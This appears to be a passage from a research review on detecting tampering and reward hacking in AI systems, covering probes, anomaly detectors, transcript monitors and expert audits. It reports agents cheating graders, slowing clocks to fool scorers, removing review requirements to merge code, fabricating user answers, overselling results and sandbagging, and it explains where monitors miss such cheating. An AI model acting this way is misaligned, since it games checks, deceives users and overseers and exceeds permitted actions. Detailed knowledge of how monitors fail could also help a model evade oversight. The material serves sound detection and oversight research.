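Let $\mathbf{h}(x)$ be the activation vector at the last position, and let $U^+$ and $U^-$ be the untrusted examples with all measurements positive and with at least one negative. PACE finds the difference between the two groups' averages and subtracts each vector's component along it:

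$$\mathbf{d}=E_{U^+}[\mathbf{h}]-E_{U^-}[\mathbf{h}], \qquad \pi(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d}}\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The paper describes this step as removing the information from both the trusted and untrusted sets, but its formula for $\mathbf{d}$ uses only the untrusted set. The formula makes more sense, because if the step removed all linear information about the measurements from the trusted set, the linear probe would have nothing left to learn there.

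A two-dimensional example shows how PACE can work. Suppose the first coordinate mostly reflects whether the measurements are positive, and the second whether the diamond is there. Real positives are at $(3,1)$ and negatives at $(-3,-1)$ in both the trusted and untrusted sets. Fake positives are at $(5,-1)$, with a higher first coordinate because a rewritten measurement that always returns the same number is especially easy to predict.

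A probe fitted on the trusted set would use the direction from $(-3,-1)$ to $(3,1)$, which gives a score of $3h_1+h_2$. A real positive scores 10 and a fake one scores 14, so the probe ranks the fake as more genuine.

Now suppose that a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, as in the diamonds dataset. The average of all the untrusted positives is $0.8\times(3,1)+0.2\times(5,-1)=(3.4,0.6)$. Subtracting the average of the negatives gives $\mathbf{d}=(6.4,1.6)$, which has the same direction as $(4,1)$. Once PACE removes that direction, only $4h_2-h_1$ still varies.

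| Case | Position | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | $(3,1)$ | 10 | 1 |
| Negative | $(-3,-1)$ | −10 | −1 |
| Fake positive | $(5,-1)$ | 14 | −9 |

The probe fitted on the trusted set after erasure associates higher values with success. It correctly ranks the fake positive below the real one, and even below the ordinary failures.

The method works here because the fake positives shift the average of the untrusted positives away from the real ones. The erased direction therefore differs slightly from the direction between trusted successes and trusted failures, so erasing it leaves a small difference between the two groups. Without any fake positives, $\mathbf{d}$ would be $(6,2)$, which is the direction between the two groups. Erasing it would put both groups at the same point, and the probe could not separate them.

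If a fifth of the positives are fake, the distance between the trusted groups falls from about 6.3 to about 0.5, which modest noise could hide. If half are fake, the distance is about 1.1. This fits what Roger and colleagues found when they varied the mixture of the diamonds dataset: PACE overtook the evidence and dirtiness probes when fake positives were numerous relative to real ones. Developers wouldn't know that proportion in practice, which is a reason to prefer the evidence and dirtiness probes or to combine all three.

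### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning (EFT) is based on the idea that real positives share a common cause with trusted ones. Suppose the predictor first computes whether the diamond is there and whether each measurement has been rigged, then predicts a positive measurement if either is true. When it is trained to predict whether all the measurements are positive, it learns to use both routes, because both lead to the right prediction.

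EFT tries to train a combined prediction that uses only the diamond. It leaves out the combined loss on untrusted examples with all measurements positive, the only ones where rigging alone could make the combined answer "yes". It still trains the individual predictions on them, so that the model goes on computing what it needs for those. The objective is to minimise

$$E_{T\cup U^-}\Big[\ell_0+\sum_i \ell_i\Big]+E_{U^+}\Big[\sum_i \ell_i\Big].$$

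The printed formula has $T\cup U^-$ in both terms, and the sentence introducing it excludes the untrusted negatives instead of the positives. Both appear to be mistakes, because the appendix excludes the untrusted positives, and only that version fits the reasoning. An untrusted example with a negative measurement almost never has a diamond, so its combined label of "no" is safe to learn from. A fake positive has a combined label of "yes" even though it has no diamond, so training on it would teach the model the error that EFT is meant to avoid.

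Like the guesses of Rob the Robot, the method fails if the predictor uses a separate rule for each measurement on untrusted examples.

EFT scored 0.89 on the diamonds dataset, but probably not for the intended reason. The first half of the method, which trains the combined prediction on everything except untrusted positives, scored 0.90 on its own. The second half, which was supposed to preserve the individual predictions, made no visible difference. EFT was more consistent than PACE across the eight versions of the dataset, although its average score was lower.

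### How close the techniques came to the ceiling

Roger and colleagues estimated what was achievable by training detectors on the true labels, either by fitting a linear probe to the predictor's activations or by fine-tuning the whole model. The fine-tuned model gives a loose upper limit, because it may learn things the predictor never represented. The linear probe misses anything the activations encode nonlinearly. Its score also depended on the learning rate, and was higher on the diamonds dataset when the rate was 16 times the usual one.

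| Dataset | Best technique without true labels | Other techniques | Distance from the true-label probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Evidence of tampering (0.93) | Dirtiness (0.91), EFT (0.89) and PACE also beat the baselines | At most 0.07 |
| Generated stories | Evidence of tampering | Dirtiness and PACE somewhat worse; EFT and the baselines failed | Large; the true-label probe was nearly perfect |
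| Text properties | Evidence of tampering | Dirtiness also beat the baselines; EFT failed | Clear gap |
| Function correctness | Simple baselines | None significantly better | Large |

The paper is inconsistent about the gap. According to its summary table, four techniques came close to the true-label probe on the diamonds, but according to the results text, none did. In the discussion, the techniques are said to have almost matched the probe on both the diamonds and the stories. Roger and colleagues write in the forum post about the work that no technique came close.

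The discussion is too optimistic about the stories, where the true-label probe was close to perfect and the best technique was far from it. On the diamonds, whether the evidence probe came close depends on how small a gap has to be to count as close. Its AUROC was 0.93 and the maximum is 1, so it was at most 0.07 behind. But small differences in AUROC matter a lot near the top of the scale. If scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 catches about 67% of fake positives at a 5% false alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 95%.

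An operator also has to choose a threshold without labels. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the positive examples and assumed that the lower one consisted of fakes. They then set a threshold intended to let 5% of fakes through. It let through 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. The researchers warn that real data may form more than two clusters.

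Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that catches 95% of fakes also flags about a third of real successes. In 1,000 positive examples with the diamonds' training mixture, 200 would be fake. The detector would flag about 190 of them along with about 260 real successes, so only about 42% of its flags would be correct. This false-alarm rate may be acceptable for filtering training data, where losing some good examples does little harm. But if an expert has to investigate each flag, more than half of the investigations would be of real successes.

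Roger and colleagues held out a quarter of the hard code templates from each version of the diamonds dataset, and the techniques did about as well on programs that used only the held-out templates. A detector trained on known tricks can therefore catch at least some new ones, though the same people wrote all the templates. The techniques did worse with smaller Pythia models, which had been trained on little code, and results varied widely depending on which templates were held out.

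The scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which techniques to include in the main part of the paper. But the evidence probe may be able to score above 0.93, since Daniels and colleagues got higher scores from it in their rerun with a slightly different predictor.

### Why function correctness was different

The researchers mainly blame the weak predictor for the low scores on function correctness. Even training on the true labels did not make the model good at identifying correct functions. If the activations hold little information about correctness, no method can extract much from them. The researchers also tried a model with 16 billion parameters on the human-written problems alone, but it predicted the tests poorly, so they made most of the dataset from easier problems written by a language model.

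A weak predictor explains why every score was low, but not why the simple baselines beat the techniques designed to improve on them, a result that surprised Roger and colleagues. The way they built the dataset suggests several reasons.

The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer, whereas most untrusted functions are presumably longer. Dirtiness probing could therefore separate trusted from untrusted positives by length, which wouldn't help tell real untrusted positives from fake ones because both are mostly long. The probe for evidence of tampering could use the same shortcut, because its clean group consists of short functions and its tampered group mostly of longer ones.

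Even if the evidence probe avoids that shortcut, it may learn to detect expected test failures rather than incorrect functions, which are what the developer wants it to detect. A function that passes some tests and fails others is incorrect, but the predictor's activations represent more directly which tests will fail. A probe that detects only expected failures would miss a fake positive, which passes every test.

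PACE has too few fakes to work with. Fakes make up 11% of untrusted positives here, compared with 20% in the diamonds dataset, and in the two-dimensional example the usable signal shrinks roughly in proportion to their share. EFT depends on the predictor evaluating the function as a whole before predicting each test, which the predictor may never do.

The baseline trained on trusted data has none of these problems. It learns from short functions correctly labelled as right or wrong, which gives it a crude but relevant notion of correctness that can carry over to longer code. When failures leave no distinctive evidence, a few reliable labels on easy cases may be more useful than a clever method for using the untrusted data. This matters for U-Sophistry, where errors usually show no visible trace of tampering and developers can often get expert verdicts on the simpler outputs.

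### Mechanistic anomaly detection

EFT and dirtiness probing are rough attempts at mechanistic anomaly detection, a more general approach that Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. It aims to flag an output when the model produced it for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks ordinary. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* applies the idea to sensor tampering. The argument resembles the one about Rob the Robot. Real and faked readings are coherent for different reasons, and inspecting the predictor might reveal the difference.

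The centre is unsure whether assuming a difference in mechanism is enough to make detection possible. Deciding which differences matter is also a problem. A real success obtained by a new method will involve some unfamiliar computation, and a useful detector must not flag it merely for being new. Ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, would flag it.

The main experimental test used "quirky" models, which answer correctly for one character (Alice) and by a fallible rule of thumb for another (Bob). EleutherAI first reported an average AUROC of 0.95 at telling the two modes apart, and nearly 0.99 on datasets where the models had learned the quirk strongly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the test with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, so that detectors couldn't simply recognise "Alice". The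 trusted set had only Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test set came from the hardest quarter. The change made detection no better on nearly every dataset compared, and much worse on many.

Their basic detector measures how far a test example's activations $\mathbf{x}$ are from the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of the trusted ones, allowing for how much the trusted activations normally vary in each direction:

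$$D(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. A deviation of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as 20 where it is 0.1. This detector needs only trusted data, so it could in principle catch an anomaly the first time it appears. Others also use a batch of unlabelled test data, which suits a developer who can tolerate some failures while collecting examples.

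The best detector of the second type looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do. It had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that used trusted data alone did modestly worse on average. Arithmetic was generally the easiest subject, and on the others Llama's average scores were all below 0.8, with many near chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

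Some of the poor detection was due to label imbalance in the data. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector trained on the easy questions could flag any hard one as abnormal. The researchers excluded cases in which a model had not learned the quirk, but kept this one to test how detectors would handle the imbalance. Label imbalance can't explain all of it, because detection was also poor when Llama had learned the quirk for judging whether a text was positive or negative, where the imbalance was much smaller.

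Combining detectors may not help much either, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Across tasks, the scores of the distance measure above and another outlier method had a correlation of 0.97. Performance also closely followed how well a straight boundary could separate the two modes in the activations, so the detectors probably all relied on the same signal.

The results also show that a detector can pick up a mechanistic anomaly even when the answer is correct. When Bob's rule of thumb gave the right answer, the best detector still separated Bob from Alice on Mistral with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 when their answers differed. On Llama it did slightly better when they agreed. The method is supposed to work this way, since the mechanism is unusual in both cases. But if Bob were right half the time, a perfect anomaly detector would flag as many correct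 answers as wrong ones. A developer using one against U-Sophistry would still need a second check to find which flagged outputs were wrong.

### Attributing an output to trusted examples

All of these detectors look for unusual activations, but an adversary can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the model's weights instead. It measures how far a set of trusted examples can account for a given output. If none of them can, the output probably came from some other mechanism.

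The method nudges the weights at random many times, staying close to their trained values. After each nudge, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the test output. No correct answer is available for the test input, so the loss measures how strongly the altered model still supports the answer that the original model gave. If two outputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. With $n$ trusted examples $z_j$, a test input $x$ and the model's original answer $\hat y$, the basic score is the average correlation over the altered weights $\mathbf{w}$:

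$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell(z_j;\mathbf{w}),\,\ell(x,\hat{y};\mathbf{w})\big).$$

A low score indicates an anomaly. The method needs a small trusted set and access to the weights, but not the original training data.

Its theoretical justification concerns "sharp" and "flat" directions in the space of possible weights. A small move in a sharp direction changes the model's performance on trusted examples, while a move in a flat direction hardly affects it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mainly on flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would damage normal performance and ordinary testing would reveal it.

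Suppose the loss on a trusted example depends on one weight, and the loss on a test output depends equally on that weight and a second one. If the random nudges are equally large for both weights, the losses have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. But the method samples weights that keep the trusted loss low, so the second weight can move further. If it moves three times as far, the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. For an output that depends on the second weight alone, the correlation is zero.

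The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of language model backdoor the researchers tested, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. It also did better than existing methods on a standard set of backdoored image models. Preliminary evidence suggests it can detect images altered to fool a classifier and images unlike the training data.

### What backdoors can show about behaviour without a trigger

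Lyons Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. They hope that detectors developed on backdoors will carry over to those settings, but the argument about flat directions is a reason to doubt this for U-Sophistry.

A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged because its designer wants the model to pass ordinary tests. This requirement keeps the hidden mechanism separate from the normal one. RLHF imposes no such separation because it applies the same reward to every problem. The weights that make wrong arguments coherent probably also make right ones coherent, so small changes to those weights would affect both, and the effects would be highly correlated.

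The programming example raises the same difficulty. A model that has learned to handle simple inputs may use the same routine on every problem. The resulting program is correct if the problem has only simple inputs, but wrong if there are hard cases the routine misses. The mechanism behind trusted examples of correct programs could then also explain the wrong one. A mechanistic anomaly detector would correctly find no anomaly in the wrong program, since nothing unusual happened inside the model.

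Trusted examples are also harder to choose without a trigger. A developer looking for a backdoor can use any ordinary input, but one looking for U-Sophistry would need outputs known to be correct. Careful experts can supply those mostly for easier problems, so the detector might flag a sound answer to a hard problem simply because the model had to do something different to find it.

The best counterargument is that some of the anomalies in the image experiments had no planted trigger. If the method can detect when a model handles an unfamiliar image in an unfamiliar way, it might also detect guessing. A model may rely on different weights when it invents a quotation than when it copies a real one from the passage, even though training never deliberately separated the two. That would make fabricated evidence a more promising target than faulty reasoning.

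The detectors were inconsistent even on the quirky models, which were an easier test because researchers had trained them to behave in two distinct ways and their prompts contained a cue. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on the one that detected the sleeper agents, fitting it to common misconceptions and correct statements. It was substantially weaker at detecting faulty rules of thumb than the original had been at detecting defection.

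A fair test would run functional attribution on an RLHF-trained model, using expert-verified programs as the trusted set, and compare the attribution scores of correct and incorrect programs written for the same problems.

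## Tampering that arises unprompted in coding agents

The tampering in the Redwood datasets came from templates and prompts, not from a trained model trying to raise its own score. Coding agents now provide examples of unprompted tampering. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, asked one agent to make a fine-tuning script run faster while still training the model properly. The agent linked to the reference model and passed it off as the newly trained one.

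*METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted on LessWrong, describes another case, in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that the grader needed to time it accurately. The measurements of correctness and speed both indicated success, although the routine had calculated nothing. Roger and colleagues call this kind of result a fake positive.

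Nobody had asked for these shortcuts, and asking o3 to avoid them made little difference. On one task it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts, and the rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the instructions. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

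METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try.

### The MALT dataset

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks. A transcript records an agent's messages, commands and code, and sometimes its written reasoning. Only 103 of the transcripts show unprompted reward hacking. METR found them by looking for abnormally high scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having a model classify runs. People reviewed every case before it went into the dataset.

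The labels record attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which trains a monitor on a coding agent's internal states, does the same. A failed attempt is still evidence of how the agent behaves, and there is no need to determine whether it changed the score.

METR also looked for natural sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but found only minor signs, such as agents giving up early. It therefore produced 1,505 runs by prompting models to misbehave, for example by sabotaging the task without letting it show in their code or output. The models often mentioned these instructions in their reasoning, which would have made the misbehavior too easy for a monitor to detect, so METR had another model edit the mentions out, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

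Prompting models to reward hack did not work very well, so the reward hacking in MALT is natural, while nearly all the sandbagging is induced. The dataset therefore can't show whether monitors catch natural or induced versions of the same behaviour more easily.

### How well transcript monitors did

METR's monitors are language models that read a transcript in chunks and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 10, with a reason. Each chunk begins with the run's first five messages to give the monitor the task as context. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 87% of reward hacking cases and 78% of sandbagging cases.

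METR chose a 5% false-positive rate because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. If 30% of runs involve reward hacking, as with o3 on RE-Bench, about 88% of flagged runs would be actual reward hacking. At the 0.7% rate seen on HCAST, only about 11% would be.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors barely changed their scores for detecting reward hacking but lowered their scores for detecting sandbagging. METR's explanation is that an agent has to act to tamper with a grader, and its actions appear in its code or commands. Sandbagging may leave no such trace, because a deliberate mistake in a decryption program looks like an accidental one unless the agent has written down its reason for making it.

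This is plausible, but the way METR made the sandbagging runs probably exaggerates the effect. METR told the models to hide their sabotage in their code and output, which left the reasoning as the natural place to plan it. It also had only a few reward hacking runs with visible reasoning, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit there.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf models as monitors on reward hacking from six sources, including MALT. It found that the effect of showing a monitor the agents' reasoning depends on the monitor. Removing the reasoning raised the AUROC of a small Qwen model from 0.78 to 0.85, lowered that of a stronger one from 0.98 to 0.95, and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged.

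Quan and colleagues also got weaker results on MALT than METR did. Their four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another collection of long coding transcripts, than on the other sources. The two best had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on this pair. The comparison with METR is loose, because Quan and colleagues used different models and counted sabotage as reward hacking, but clearly not every capable model will reach METR's 0.96.

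Monitors can also miss obvious tampering. One agent, asked to make a program faster, replaced the system clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, so that the scorer would measure a shorter time. In a code comment, the agent described this as a way to "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and stated that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

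### What the searches could have missed

The natural cases in MALT are those that could be found through keyword searches, odd scores or review. An agent that writes "hack" in its comments is easy to find by keyword and also easy for a monitor to catch. Cheating that looks like ordinary code and earns an ordinary score is probably missing from the dataset or labeled benign.

Suppose half of all hacks are obvious and half subtle, and a monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. It then catches 55% of all hacks. If the search that built the test set found 90% of the obvious hacks and 10% of the subtle ones, the monitor would catch 83% of the hacks in that set. METR's published figures would be similar whether or not monitors miss most subtle hacks.

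METR compared two ways of detecting reward hacking on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives some idea of how much its searches miss. Checking unusually high scores found three cases and a monitor found four, with two cases in common. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, one more than they found between them. But subtle cases are likely to escape both methods, so they aren't independent and six is probably too low. The estimate also rests on very few cases.

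If METR's estimate of its labelling errors is right, the unreviewed part of MALT contains more natural cases than the searches found. METR presumes that 8,229 runs are benign but expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. The reviewed part contains only 171 natural cases of any labelled behaviour. Some of the 490 may involve nothing worse than an agent remarking that it is in a test. The errors also don't affect METR's monitor scores, which it calculated on reviewed runs only.

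The catch rate is much lower when fewer transcripts can be flagged for review. In *Misalignment classifiers*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute set a classifier to flag only about 0.1% of ordinary transcripts, and it caught 7% of METR's natural reward hacks. However, the roughly 3,000 transcripts used to set the threshold included 26 of those hacks, so even a perfect classifier, limited to three flags, could have caught at most 12% of them. The low catch rate therefore mostly reflects the limit on flags.

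METR's monitors scored better on natural reward hacking than on induced sandbagging. The probe showed the opposite pattern, catching backdoored models but failing on a model trained with an ordinary reward, but reward hacking and sandbagging are too different for the comparison to mean much. A closer parallel to the probe's result is a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, cited in Kezendirane (2026), *Hacking or Just Failing?*. Monitors trained on hacks that researchers had elicited by prompting often failed on hacks that arose during reinforcement learning.

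The institute's results suggest that detection depends more on how openly an agent reveals its motives than on whether its behaviour was induced. The classifier did well on induced agents that reasoned aloud about gaining power, but caught very few of those that hid their motives while sabotaging research. Reasoning aloud was an obvious cue, much like the trigger in the backdoored models.

### Coding sessions in ordinary use

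MALT can't show how common tampering is, because METR deliberately collected unusual runs. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) is a better source. It covers about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of sessions from developers who chose to share their logs. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical users.

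Transluce looked for overselling and evasion of monitoring. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by deleting a failing test. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. While developing the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, then reviewed the disagreements themselves.

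| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. One agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into a project's main branch. It removed the requirement, merged the code, and restored the requirement. Another was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each one and saved them as the user's decisions, and the user later asked where the answers had come from.

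The rates depend heavily on which users are sampled. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1%. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, which lowers the average.

Transluce may also have undercounted. It took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. It found lying by omission especially hard to catch, because the judge has to read an entire session to confirm that an agent never ran a test. A program with a mistake that nobody noticed, including the agent, would not count as overselling.

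OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and ..." in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from its employees, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This rate is well below Transluce's severe rates for SWE-chat, but the definitions, users and models all differ.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR (2026) could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capability, largely because the model cheated. METR usually measures capability by the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, some of Sol's submissions included code that revealed the task's hidden tests.

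| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

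METR's standard practice is to count attempts to cheat as failures, which is cautious in that cheating earns no credit. But this may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR will also count any successful cheat that its monitors and reviewers miss as a real success, so a model that hid its cheating better would appear more capable.

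METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. If OpenAI could detect and report this, METR reasoned, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

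The post that Kokotajlo shared had already described how this could happen. Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches also rewards the cheating it misses, as with lie detectors used during training. METR suggested using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function, then fixing those faults instead of penalising the cheating. A fall in detected cheating would then be better evidence that agents were cheating less.

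### Whether visible cheating is sophistry

Most of the cheating in METR's 2025 examples is not U-Sophistry. It produces wrong outputs, and the developers presumably did not intend it, but it doesn't persuade anyone who reads the transcript. The agents usually described what they were doing, and the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways. In the notation introduced at the start, such a hack exploits $e$, the proxy's own error, rather than $b$, people's misplaced approval.

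A person who sees only part of the record can be misled. Someone who looks only at the score for o3's graphics routine will think the routine is correct and extremely fast. Someone who reads only an agent's closing summary may believe that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Overselling is therefore the closest of these behaviours to U-Sophistry, and it was the most common one in Transluce's study. But Transluce measured whether a claim would mislead a reasonable user, not whether it misled the actual user, so the study provides no human false positive rate.

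A reader can also see the action and fail to recognise it as cheating. Kezendirane built a task in which an agent had to check a set of delivery orders. The visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. An agent that has finished two of four orders scores 50%, but it can raise its score to 67% by adding and completing two easy orders that nobody asked for.

After a first test with five runs, Kezendirane scripted 25 runs containing this trick. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of the 25, even though one version of its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. It had also usually described the extra orders accurately in the first test. A smaller Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing orders from the list.

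*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a stricter test, HackBench, in which a monitor has to identify the exact commands that make up a hack. This should expose some monitors that are right by accident. It may not expose the Llama model, which pointed to the correct step in Kezendirane's first five runs but misread it.

Human reviewers can also struggle to detect tampering. METR's reviewers found some cases easy because the agent had explained its strategy, but others required familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. A very fast program may contain a clever optimisation or a shortcut that works only on the grader's inputs, and a reviewer without the right expertise may approve either one. If training has made the shortcut look more like an optimisation, the result is U-Sophistry, even though the reviewer can see all the code.

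## Expert spot audits

In a spot audit, experts check a small sample of a model's outputs slowly and carefully. Ordinary reviewers can look closely at a persuasive wrong output and still approve it, so the obvious remedy is a better reviewer with more time. Wen and colleagues note that establishing the oracle reward typically takes expert evaluators without a time limit, often several per output, which costs too much for large-scale training or evaluation. Auditors try to approximate that reward on a sample small enough to afford.

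### The gap between approval and correctness

An audit is most useful when the same outputs also get a quick verdict. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that people approve in ordinary checking, and $r$ the share that experts find correct. The gap is $G = A - r$. A large gap after training might only mean that the quick evaluators are lenient, so developers also need to audit outputs from before training. U-Sophistry would appear as an increase:

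$$\Delta G = \Delta A - \Delta r.$$

In the 2024 reading task with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap between them widened by 11.2 points.

The gap can hide some of the damage because it equals the share of outputs that people wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points, but the gap widened by only about 6 because wrong rejections also rose. Auditors should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately.

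### How many outputs to check

Suppose a share $\pi$ of outputs is wrong and the auditor notices a share $d$ of the wrong ones. Each randomly chosen output has a probability $\pi d$ of being wrong and noticed, so the chance of noticing nothing in $n$ outputs is $(1-\pi d)^n$. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\pi d)} \approx \frac{3}{\pi d}.$$

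| Auditor | Outputs needed if 5% are wrong | Outputs needed if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notices every error | 59 | 299 |
| Notices 59.0% | 101 | 507 |
| Notices 34.9% | 171 | 857 |

The lower two rows use the timed readers from the 2024 experiment, who did not approve 59.0% of wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward and 34.9% after it. At the same true error rate, training increased the number of outputs to check from 101 to 171. Experts working without a time limit should do better than these readers. But 34.9% slightly overstates how many errors the readers noticed, because it counts "unsure" as noticing the error.

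The formula also shows that a clean audit is weaker evidence when the auditor misses errors. If a perfect auditor checks 59 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. If the auditor notices only 34.9% of errors, the same result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

Comparing two models takes much more work than finding one error. Suppose training raises the share of approved outputs that are wrong from 8% to 12%. Auditors who make no mistakes would need to check about 880 approved outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Developers could reduce this number by auditing both models on the same questions, or by choosing tasks where the models make more mistakes.

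### Whether auditors can be misled too

Developers could usually spot earlier kinds of reward hacking by reading a few examples. Wen and colleagues warn that this may not work for U-Sophistry, because developers are human and the model may mislead them too. They include themselves and their readers in the warning. But they did not vary their evaluators' ability, so their experiment doesn't show how far the warning applies to auditors. An auditor could have more time, better access to the sources and more expertise than those evaluators, and there is some evidence on each.

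Some of the evidence on time comes from *QuALITY*, the dataset behind the reading task. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave five people 40 seconds to search each passage and another five seconds to choose an answer. Most of them chose wrongly on 49.9% of the questions. On a sample of 367 questions, three new people per question worked without a time limit, and their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time. The contrast is partly by design, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right. The study also didn't have anyone argue for a wrong answer.

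Careful reading need not take longer per question. Pang and colleagues estimate that people checking the questions without a time limit spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions. That is about three minutes per question, the same as Wen and colleagues allowed, but these people read the passage once for all 20 questions. An auditor could also check many outputs about the same document or software project, although errors in such a batch may be related, which would make the sample less informative than its size suggests.

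A little extra time seems to help much less. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested time limits of up to 120 seconds on a pilot group of judges. More time helped most when judges had only the passage. The researchers concluded that time probably wasn't the main influence on accuracy when judges also had arguments to read. Two minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage, so this doesn't contradict the results from QuALITY. The findings suggest that auditors need enough time to study the source, and that more time with the argument alone may not help.

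A judge needs access to the source, because without it they have little besides plausibility to go on. The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues is indirect evidence that supplying the source helps. But access is not sufficient, since Wen and colleagues' readers could search the passage and still approved most of the wrong answers.

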